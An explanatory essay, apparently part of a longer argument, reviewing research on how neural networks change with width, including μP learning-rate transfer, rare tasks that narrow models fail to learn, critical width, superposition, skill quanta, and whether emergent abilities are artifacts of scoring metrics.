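If doubling a model's size hardly lowers its error, two models of the same size must agree closely on average. For example, if doubling would lower the error by 0.001, the average squared difference between their outputs is at most 0.004. They could still differ by 2 on one input in every thousand. The bound also compares only models of the same size, so it doesn't directly limit the difference between a small model and a large one.

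Real models differ in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, on three language tests. BERT-Large was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the much smaller BERT-Mini, but it was worse on at least 1 to 4% of the individual questions, even after accounting for randomness in training. *Predicting on the Edge* (2022) cites another of their comparisons, in which BERT-Large did better than BERT-Base on 7% of questions and worse on 4.5%. Performance therefore changed on 11.5% of the questions, although the net gain was only 2.5 points.

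These models differ in depth as well as width, so they don't test the convergence theorem. They do show that two accuracy figures reveal little about individual answers. Zhong and colleagues also found that on questions where BERT-Medium improved over BERT-Mini, BERT-Large tended to improve further, which favors prediction from small models.

The choice of measure matters too. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the similarity of representations across 406 pairs of language models. The average was 0.904 on centered kernel alignment, the measure Vyas and colleagues used for their feature kernels, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs and equals 1 for a perfect match. The average was only 0.562 on a measure of whether two models place the same inputs closest to a given one. Models can evidently share the overall arrangement of inputs while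 differing in many of the nearest neighbors.

Different language models also tend to represent a sentence more similarly when it is more predictable, according to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026). The correlation is weak, about 0.19 after controlling for other sentence properties. Still, it suggests that a test set of ordinary sentences overstates how well models match on unusual ones, which safety researchers often care about.

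### Why a shared learning rate proves little

Under μP, networks of different widths have the same best learning rate, but this is only indirect evidence that they train alike. Noci and colleagues point out that the shared rate is puzzling, because it appears to have converged while the loss still improves with width.

Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its steepest direction. If the loss were a simple bowl with sharpness λ, training would overshoot and diverge at any learning rate above 2/λ. With λ = 20, for example, the limit is 0.1. In experiments under μP, sharpness rose during training to a level that barely depended on width and then stayed there. In the same experiments, networks of different widths grew less alike in their loss and neural tangent kernel. Sharpness limits the learning rate, but it only describes the loss's curvature near the current weights, and networks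 that compute very different functions can have the same sharpness.

Ghosh and colleagues looked at training progress itself. They first smoothed the path of the weights by averaging over neighboring steps. At each step, they then took the gradient G of a weight matrix, which records how the loss depends on each weight, and the change δW in that matrix. From these they formed the matrix

S = ½(Gᵀ δW + δWᵀ G).

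The eigenvalues of S add up to the approximate change in loss from that step, and each eigenvalue is the contribution of one direction. The "top-k" part of the progress is the sum of the k largest contributions at every step, for all matrices, and the residual is the rest.

They applied this to four-layer transformers of widths 128 to 2,048, trained on WikiText-103 with Adam. With k = 60, the top part was nearly the same at every width throughout training and accounted for most of the fall in loss. The residual improved with width, especially late in training. It also depended less on the learning rate than the top part did, so the top part largely determined which rate was best. The best rate at width 128 was essentially the best at 2,048 too.

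A made-up formula shows the consequence. Let the loss at learning rate η and width N be

loss = 2 + (η − 1)² + 10/√N.

The best learning rate is 1 at every width. The loss at that rate is 3 for N = 100 and 2.1 for N = 10,000. The wider network's lower loss comes entirely from the last term, which does not affect the best learning rate. Knowing that two networks share their best settings therefore gives no information about that term or any ability it might represent.

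Ghosh and colleagues also examined which examples depend on the residual. For each picture in CIFAR-10, they calculated the average rank of the directions that contributed to learning it. In a two-layer network of width 128, the average was about 13, so most pictures relied on the leading directions. The pictures with the lowest ranks were simple images of airplanes, and those with the highest were complicated images from several classes. The set of easy pictures was similar across widths, while the set of hard ones varied more. On the hardest 5%, the best learning rate shifted clearly as width grew, and the rate tuned at width 128 worked noticeably worse. In this experiment, the differences between narrow and wide networks were concentrated in the hard pictures. Ghosh and colleagues have not yet repeated this analysis on language models.

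Even the best learning rate can change unexpectedly with width. In one artificial task under μP, it stayed the same up to width 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, so the old rate was clearly a poor choice for wider networks. Tests at every width up to 8,192 would have given no warning. Bietti, Ghosh and colleagues proved a more reassuring result for a simple linear model trained for a fixed number of steps, in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer for Gradient Descent in Sketched Linear Regression*. As the small model used for tuning gets wider, the extra loss from reusing its best rate in a very wide model shrinks faster than the small model's own gap to the limit. When training also gets longer as the model widens, their proof needs an extra condition on how training length and width grow.

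A whole loss curve is more informative than a learning rate. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of widths 768 to 2,048 under μP to predict pieces of images or moves in chess games. They trained the larger models for longer, as compute-optimal training requires. For each model, they subtracted the unavoidable loss, divided the resulting curve by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves fell on top of each other. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different-sized models differed less, for much of training, than the original curves from repeated runs of a single model.

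The match is a sensitive test of training. In a separate experiment with simpler networks, replacing μP with a constant learning rate eliminated the match even where the final losses were almost identical. This is good evidence for a kind of consistency across scales that persists as training lengthens, whereas Vyas and colleagues saw drift.

Dividing each model's loss by its final loss removes the difference between a good model and a bad one. Suppose the avoidable loss is a/√x + a, where x is the completed fraction of training, and a is 0.5 for a small model and 0.1 for a large one. A quarter of the way through, the losses are 1.5 and 0.3, and at the end they are 1.0 and 0.2. Each model's loss at the quarter mark is 1.5 times its final loss, so the rescaled curves coincide, although the large model's loss is a fifth of the small one's. Qiu and colleagues found that models of different sizes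 make relative progress at the same speed, but did not compare what the models had learned. Their largest transformers had about 80 million weights.

### How developers actually train

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained under μP. Whether premise 2 is true depends on how closely developers follow μP, and accounts of this differ. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant practice for large models as the standard parameterization, with one learning rate for all layers that developers retune at each size. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) notes that many language models with published recipes have used variants of μP, and that some commercial models probably use something similar.

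With the standard parameterization, the best learning rate in practice often falls only as about 1/√N, where N is the network's width. Between widths 256 and 4,096, that reduces the rate by a factor of 4, instead of the 16 that 1/N scaling would give. In theory the parameterization should work badly, because the 1/N learning rate that keeps it stable also ends feature learning.

Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function. With a squared loss, the correction sent back through the network is f − y, the difference between output and target, so the correction explodes if the output does. Language models use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the scores into probabilities p. The correction is then p − y, which can't exceed 1 in size however large the scores become, because p and y both lie between 0 and 1. In their analysis of SGD with a learning rate of 1/√N, the scores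 grow in proportion to √N, but training stays stable and the hidden layers keep learning features at a constant rate, although the first layer gradually stops learning them. The predicted learning rates fitted well with experiments on language models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

The convergence theorem guarantees a definite, finite output for each input. Under this analysis, the scores have no finite limit. Widening a network from 4,096 to 16,384 would roughly double them and move the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A defender of premise 2 could switch to a different infinite-width description from Haas and colleagues, which includes feature learning, but the measurements made under μP would not show how close small models are to that limit.

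Models that do follow μP depart from its assumptions in another way. μP gives wider networks smaller updates because an update is aligned with the data that produced it, so its effects add up over more neurons. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment while training LLaMA-style language models. The extra effect that μP assumes in wider layers appeared only briefly, at the start of training. Afterwards, changing the weights by a given percentage changed the representations by about the same percentage at any width. But under μP, the weights of a layer 16 times as wide change by only a quarter as large a percentage, so the layer would learn too slowly.

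Part of the reason is batch size. The infinite-width limit holds the batch fixed while the network grows, so the batch becomes tiny relative to the width. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens in layers with at most 6,144 inputs. Each token's contribution to an update is mixed with random contributions from all the others, which together are about √(1,048,576/6,144), or 13, times as strong if the tokens are unrelated.

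In practice, μP works because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once this shrinking balances the growth caused by training updates, the percentage change per step depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay strength. Many developers use a version of weight decay that keeps this product the same when μP lowers the learning rate. The percentage changes then stay equal across widths, which overrides μP's rule for most of training. Kosson and colleagues found that μP then mainly acts as a gentler start, and that a suitable warm-up schedule could largely replace it. Kalra and Barkeshli, in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, instead attribute μP's benefit overwhelmingly to a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

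Haas and colleagues also disagree with Kosson and colleagues about alignment. Haas and colleagues found that alignment hardly depended on width even after about 2,000 batches, as infinite-width theory predicts. They measured it using the largest effect a weight change could have, and warned that the more common kind of measure, based on the overall size of the change, can be misleading as training proceeds. Kosson and colleagues used the more common kind. But their conclusion about weight decay also rests on their finding that learning rates carried over between widths much better with the version of weight decay that overrides μP.

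A recipe that departs from μP can still produce networks that train alike at every width. Kosson and colleagues found that, with the right weight decay, representations changed at similar rates in narrow and wide networks. But networks whose representations change at the same rate can still learn different things. Premises 2 and 3 both require an input-by-input comparison across widths, and nobody appears to have published one for a large language model trained with this kind of recipe.

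## Tasks that narrow networks fail to learn

Finite-width bias measures how far narrow networks collectively fall short, but it doesn't show which tasks they fail to learn. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that these are mainly rare and complicated tasks. A narrow network could often learn such a task if it trained on nothing else. When it trains on a mixture of tasks, however, it uses its limited capacity for whatever lowers the total loss most, which leaves none for the rare task.

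They start from a formula that researchers often fit to the losses of many language models:

loss = L₀ + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here P is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. More data shrinks only the last term. Suppose that A is 100 and α is 0.5. A model with 1 million weights stays at least 0.1 above L₀, however long it trains. A model with 100 million weights has a size term of only 0.01, so even if limited data adds 0.02, it ends up 0.03 above L₀. With enough data, a model with 16 million weights could match that loss, because its size term is 0.025, but the model with 1 million weights could not.

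Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas may not hold for unlimited data. A gap in average loss could also mean that the small model is slightly worse at everything. To find out what the gap consists of, they studied an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly.

### The features a network keeps

Every example in this problem belongs to one of several tasks, and the network has to predict some numbers from an input x. The correct answer depends on certain features, which here are directions in input space, and no two tasks share a feature. Each feature has a strength λ, which is the loss on its task if the network doesn't use the feature.

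The network first compresses x into N numbers that all the tasks share. Each task has its own output layer, which calculates the answer from those numbers. The compression is the bottleneck because N numbers can hold only N features.

If a network ignores a feature, the total loss rises by the feature's strength times the frequency of its task. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility:

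utility = π × λ,

where π is the share of examples that belong to the task. They proved that the network of width N with the lowest total loss keeps exactly the N features with the highest utility. A network could also use one of its N numbers to store a mixture of two features. But this saves only a weighted average of their utilities, which never exceeds the larger one.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the examples and its jth feature has strength 1/j². A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 1, so that feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth has a utility of 0.99/100, or 0.0099.

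| Width | Feature added at this width | Its utility | Total loss | Loss on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Common, no. 8 | 0.0155 | 0.126 | 1 |
| 9 | Common, no. 9 | 0.0122 | 0.114 | 1 |
| 10 | Rare | 0.0100 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 11 | Common, no. 10 | 0.0099 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 12 | Common, no. 11 | 0.0082 | 0.086 | 0 |

At width 9, features of the common task fill all nine places. At width 10, the rare feature fills the new place because it reduces the total loss slightly more than the tenth common feature would. The rare task's loss drops from 1 (complete failure) to 0 (perfect performance). The total loss falls by only 0.0100, similar to the falls of 0.0122 at width 9 and 0.0099 at width 11.

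Here the total loss converges smoothly to zero as the network widens, even though the ability to do the rare task appears abruptly. The loss stays close to 1/N throughout, so a graph of it would show nothing unusual at width 10. Yet no network narrower than 10 can do the rare task at all, while the limit does it perfectly. Averaging many networks of width 9 would not help, since the best networks of that width all lack the same feature.

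The gain is this abrupt because the rare task has only one feature. If its features also had strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the network would learn the first three at widths 10, 21 and 32, and the task would improve in stages. The calculation also assumes that training finds the best network of each width. At width 10, the rare feature's advantage is only 0.0001, so a real run might end before the network learned it. A very short run might include too few rare examples for even an extremely wide network to learn the task. The infinite-width limit for that number of steps would then lack the ability too.

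### Critical width

Write μ_N for the utility of the Nth most useful common feature. The critical width of a rare feature is the smallest N for which

μ_N ≤ π × λ,

with the rare task's frequency and the rare feature's strength on the right. In the example it is 10. If the rare task made up one example in 10,000, its critical width would be 100, and at one in a million it would be 1,000.

Competition from the common task matters as much as the rare task itself, because a complicated common task uses capacity that a simple one would leave free. If the strengths of the common features fell more slowly, as 1/j^1.5, the critical width would be 22 for a task with a frequency of 1% and 465 for one with a frequency of 0.01%.

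Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training such networks. Their sharpest test used 32 tasks with one feature each, all of strength 1, so the theory predicts that the most frequent task appears at width 1, the second most frequent at width 2, and so on up to width 32. They trained networks at 17 widths between 1 and 64, and the tasks appeared where predicted, apart from small discrepancies due to gaps between the tested widths.

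In other runs, the tasks differed in complexity, and frequency alone no longer predicted the learning order. Some features of the rarest task had higher utility than the minor features of more common tasks, and the networks learned the higher-utility features first.

Longer training made no difference in this setting. When Huang and colleagues extended runs at six widths from 100,000 steps to a million, the loss on tasks that a network had not learned stayed near the loss from always guessing the average.

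### How common tasks erase rare ones

The theorem identifies the best network of each width but doesn't describe how training reaches it. A network can learn about a rare task only when an example of it appears in training. Between those examples, examples of the common tasks keep changing the same weights.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's weights and the feature of the common task. The neuron handles only the common task at θ = 0 and only the rare task at θ = 90°. While θ is small, each example of the rare task multiplies θ by about 1 + 2η, where η is the learning rate, and each example of the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η.

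With η = 0.01, one rare example raises θ by 2%. If nine common examples follow, θ falls to 85% of its value before the rare example. If 99 follow, it falls to 14%. θ therefore shrinks with each cycle, and the neuron never learns the rare task. When Huang and colleagues simulated two neurons instead of one, each specialized in one task, and the network kept what it had learned about the rare task.

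In larger networks, the common tasks change the weights only through features that the network has not yet captured. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most

2√(μ₁δ),

where μ₁ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network still lacks. In the example with 99% common data, a network that has the best nine common features has a bound of 0.64. With the best 100, the bound is 0.20. Once a wide network has learned nearly everything about the common tasks, they hardly disturb its weights, and small gains on the rare task can accumulate.

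To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch, so the task's overall frequency was the same in every run. At the longest gap, the batch contained roughly 400 rare examples out of 512. Narrow networks briefly learned the rare task after each such batch but lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks kept part of it and built on it. Longer gaps harmed networks of every width, but they harmed narrow ones far more.

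The utility theorem alone can't explain this result, because the gaps don't change the utility of any feature. A narrow network can thus fail at a rare task either because even the best network of that width doesn't perform it, or because training erases what the network learned before the next example appears. The difference matters in practice because developers can counter erasure by changing when the examples appear.

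### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo, a family of openly available language models. They trained models of five sizes, with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Width ranged from 64 to 4,096. All but the smallest model had 16 layers, so the sizes differed mainly in width.

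The researchers inserted two tasks into this text that ordinary text almost certainly doesn't contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear, and a third token indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. The tokens' ordinary meanings don't reveal their numbers, so a model has to learn the numbering from examples. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing.

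Task frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They were also more accurate on pairs they had never seen, which means they had learned the hidden numbering and not just a list of answers. On modular addition, only larger models with frequent examples went from memorizing the training pairs to solving new ones.

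Huang and colleagues also plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary web text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, with larger models only moving along it faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. Models of different sizes can therefore train alike on common text but differently on a rare task in the same run. This is compatible with the close agreement that Vyas and colleagues found on average text, since rare tasks contribute almost nothing to the average.

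The timing of examples mattered in the language models too. Task loss was almost the same when the examples came one per batch or in small groups a few batches apart, but it was higher when 100 arrived together every 100 batches.

Huang and colleagues then examined the gradients of the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task most. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. For the model with 1 billion weights, the similarity was 0.00008 on average, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly changed what the model had learned about the task. For the model with 20 million weights, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and it varied widely from batch to batch. In that model, training on ordinary text repeatedly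 moved the weights that the task needed.

The small model's average similarity isn't evidence of erasure by itself, because a positive similarity means that ordinary text pushes the weights in a direction that helps the task. The swings between batches and the finding that larger models kept more of the improvement after each batch of examples together support the explanation better. The measurement also covers only selected neurons in a single layer.

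The small models may also have failed partly because they trained slowly. Huang and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.0003, for every size, but in standard practice the best rate usually falls as networks widen, so 0.0003 may have suited the large models better.

Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test larger language models or models trained for unusually long. They chose task frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so results may differ for extremely rare tasks. They varied only task frequency in these runs, not complexity, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They don't claim that their explanation is complete, and they consider it compatible with explanations based on what a network can represent and how efficiently it learns.

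### Whether longer training would close the gap

Larger models generally learn more from each example. If this were their only advantage, a small model would catch up on any task with enough training. The shared curve for common tasks in the OLMo runs fits this explanation. For rare tasks, the main evidence against it so far is the million-step runs on artificial regression tasks.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test with language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with web text. They then trained models of the Pythia design, with 14 to 410 million weights, on 32 billion tokens. At every mixing ratio they tried, from 10% to 40% biographies, small models remembered almost none of the facts, but above a critical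 size, accuracy rose rapidly to more than 60%. This critical size was larger when the share of biographies was lower. The transition also appeared in the loss, so it did not result from scoring answers as right or wrong.

When biographies made up 20% of the data, the accuracy of a 70-million-weight model stayed near zero even after training on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length. Each biography had appeared about 3,000 times by then, so longer training on the same mixture evidently did not make up for the model's small size.

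Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Suppose that the model can store M bits of information. One more bit about the biographies lowers the total loss by r × p, where r is the share of biographies in the data and p is the frequency of a fact within them. One more bit about web text lowers the total loss by

(1 − r) × A × α / M^(α+1),

if the loss on web text falls as A/M^α. This gain shrinks as M grows. As long as it is larger than r × p, the best use of every bit is web text, even if the model has room for all the biographies. Once it is smaller, all further capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them completely.

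Much as in the regression problem, a model learns a fact only if doing so reduces the loss more than the next best use of the same capacity. The minimum frequency at which a model of size M learns a fact should therefore fall as 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15 on synthetic biographies. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large learns facts about 14 times as rare.

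Gu and colleagues found a similar relation in published models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training data. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the minimum popularity at which models knew a fact generally fell as a power law with model size. These models differ in more than width, and page views are a rough measure, but the pattern suggests that the effect isn't limited to invented biographies.

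Gu and colleagues warn that testing small models on a small part of the data may reveal almost nothing about how larger models will perform on that part. The same warning would apply to safety tests on small models if situational awareness were a rare task of this kind.

### What a narrow network can represent

In the regression problem, even a network of width 1 can represent the rare task. A different explanation is that small networks lack abilities because they cannot represent them.

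*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes a simple model of this kind. Its N features are random mixtures of the features of an infinitely wide network. Training can strengthen or weaken these mixtures but cannot replace them. On one hard task, feature learning makes the loss fall roughly as t^(−0.57) instead of t^(−0.4), where t is the number of training steps. But the loss that remains after unlimited training shrinks with N at the same rate with or without feature learning.

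Bordelon and colleagues deliberately built this restriction into their model. They note that without it, even a model with N = 1 could fit the target perfectly. The result therefore shows what would follow if narrow networks had fixed and limited representations, but it is not evidence that real networks do.

A more serious objection to the idea of critical widths is that it assumes N dimensions hold only N features. A network can also store features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in N dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/N on average, which is 0.01 at width 100 and 0.0001 at width 10,000. A network can therefore represent many more than N features, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

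*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares networks with little superposition to networks with strong superposition. With little superposition, the loss depends on how common the missing features are, much as in the account of Huang and colleagues. With strong superposition, the loss falls as 1/N almost regardless of feature frequencies, because widening the network reduces the overlap between features. The paper reports that large language models have strong superposition and agree quantitatively with this prediction.

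If that is right, a wider network often gains a clearer version of a feature that narrow networks already have, and few features have a sharp critical width. An answer that depends on a faint feature could still switch from wrong to right as the interference falls. The two accounts may also apply to different parts of the data. The superposition result concerns average loss, to which very rare tasks contribute little, while the experiments on OLMo and on invented biographies were designed to test rare material. Nobody seems to have established how rare a feature must be before a language model leaves it out altogether instead of storing it in superposition.

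### Skills as discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and a well-trained network acquires quanta in order of how often they help with prediction.

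If the kth quantum helps on a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), a network with the first n quanta has an avoidable loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum also takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a smooth power law even though the network learns in jumps.

Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the smaller Pythia models. On their account, doubling a model's quanta, or skills, therefore lowers its avoidable loss by only about 6%. So a barely visible improvement in loss could mean that a model has twice as many skills.

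Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each input contained 100 bits plus a marker for the task, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that task was odd or even. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law. As networks with one hidden layer grew from 10 to 500 neurons, the total loss fell along a power law, but each task had a rough minimum size that networks needed to succeed at it. The networks learned the tasks only approximately in order of frequency, and the researchers suspect that random initial weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

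The evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. They also concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had no repeated runs at each size, and that it may be simpler to regard learning as smooth.

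The account of Huang and colleagues assumes less than this because it doesn't require all knowledge to come in indivisible units. It also allows a rare but strong feature to displace a common but weak one, and it explains how a network can lose, during training, a skill it had begun to learn.

Later work objects mainly to treating skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta account explains little about how skills build on each other, and that researchers often cannot interpret the quanta they extract from a model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but revises how long each takes to learn. Its alternative account predicts that loss falls at the same rate with model size as with training steps. The paper considers this prediction closer to published results but does not claim that the account fully describes scaling.

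*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Such dependencies would make it harder to predict from a task's frequency whether a narrow network will learn it. If a task requires several others, a network too narrow to learn one of them will also fail to learn the combined task, even if the training data contain many examples of it.

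### Changing the data instead of the width

More data from the same mixture leaves every frequency unchanged, so it cannot change which features are worth keeping, but changing the mixture can. In the example with nine common features, raising the rare task's share from 1% to 1.3% gives its feature a utility of 0.013, more than the 0.0122 of the ninth common feature. A network of width 9 then learns the rare task but loses the ninth common feature, which raises its loss on the common task from 0.105 to 0.118.

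Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a task more often may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. They also note that developers can train a small model on a missing task afterwards. A small model that fails to learn a task during its original training could therefore still learn it later.

Gu and colleagues found that even discarding data can help a model learn more facts. A model with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies mixed into web text. When the researchers kept only 56% of the biographies and repeated each one more often, the model correctly answered 40% of the questions about the full set. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell to near zero because each biography was again too rare. In another experiment, they added short summaries of real Wikipedia biographies, each little more than a name, a birth date and an occupation. A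 model then learned 20 times as many facts, without any increase in the overall share of biographies.

To reduce forgetting, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had language models generate text from what they had already learned and mixed that text into further training. This replay nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. Models close to saturation still had to overwrite old knowledge to absorb new information, because replay doesn't add capacity.

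The order in which a network learns tasks can also matter more than its width. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers had to learn four hidden rules for continuing sequences of numbers. When they trained on all four at once, even models with 12 layers or a width of 4,096 fitted the training data but stayed near chance on new sequences within the training budgets. Models learned additional rules when the rules were introduced step by step.

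## What counts as an emergent behavior

Whether convergence rules out emergent behavior depends on what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) brought the term into wide use for language models. It calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

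One of their examples is an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of LaMDA, a family of models from Google, rose sharply at 68 billion weights.

These comparisons don't isolate width, since the larger models also have more layers. The size at which an ability appears also depends on the training data and objective. Wei and colleagues note that better data can lower this size. Tay, in *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, reports that Google's PaLM models with 8 or 62 billion weights sometimes matched the 540-billion-weight version on hard tasks after some further training with a different mix of objectives.

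The definition runs together three claims, each of which can be true without the others:

1. The score on a test jumps as models get larger.
2. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer jumps.
3. Nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that people also use "emergent" for abilities that developers did not specifically train for and for internal models of the world. Whether a model has either of these is a separate question from whether anything changes abruptly with model size.

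### A score can jump while probabilities change smoothly

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that a correct answer consists of L tokens and that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

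| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table, while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real tokens aren't independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

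"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had to match exactly, accuracy on longer answers jumped as models grew. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size.

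A small test set can also make a model appear to lack an ability entirely. A model that gets 0.08% of answers right has a 92% chance of failing all of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way, because a model gets full credit as soon as it gives the right option even a slightly higher probability than the others. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact match. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image networks by choosing a strict enough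 metric.

A network's score can jump even when the network converges smoothly to its limit as width grows. Suppose the probability of getting a token right is 1 − 100/N, where N is the width, so that the gap to the limit shrinks as 1/N. This probability is 0.80 at width 500, 0.90 at width 1,000 and 0.98 at width 5,000, while the exact-match score on 20 tokens rises from 1% to 12% to 67%. As with the preference that changes sign, a team that knows the rate of convergence can predict the jump from smaller networks.

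### The whole task is what users meet

To write a program or carry out a plan, a model needs to get every step right. A model that gets 80% of steps right almost never completes a 20-step task, while one that gets 98% right completes it two times out of three. This difference in completion rates is visible in the exact-match score but not in the number of wrong tokens. For dangerous tasks, the exact-match score is also the more relevant measure of risk.

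Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. The post accepts that many curves no longer look abrupt under a different metric. But it argues that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, because in many tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything that follows.

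The post adds that extrapolating the success rate of each step in a task requires knowing the steps, and people often can't break a task down before somebody has solved it. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss exactly without knowing which new tasks it will complete.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They argued that a lack of partial credit can't be the full explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get right. This addresses the objection about exact match but not the one about multiple-choice grading, which also has a threshold.

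A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but grows smoothly under a finer one, such as the probability of a correct answer. The choice of definition doesn't change how the models behave, and a safety team may care about either measurement.

### Thresholds that remain under finer metrics

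Some thresholds remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss, the average loss on that text, instead of model size.

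Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of performance against loss. On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two of math word problems), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from the metric. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75. A model that knows none of the answers can get that score by assigning 25% to each of four options, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

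Du and colleagues describe a tipping point, but in their curves performance stays flat until the loss falls below 2.2 and then climbs gradually. This is stronger evidence for unpredictability than for a jump in the probability, because the flat part of a curve doesn't show where the rise will begin.

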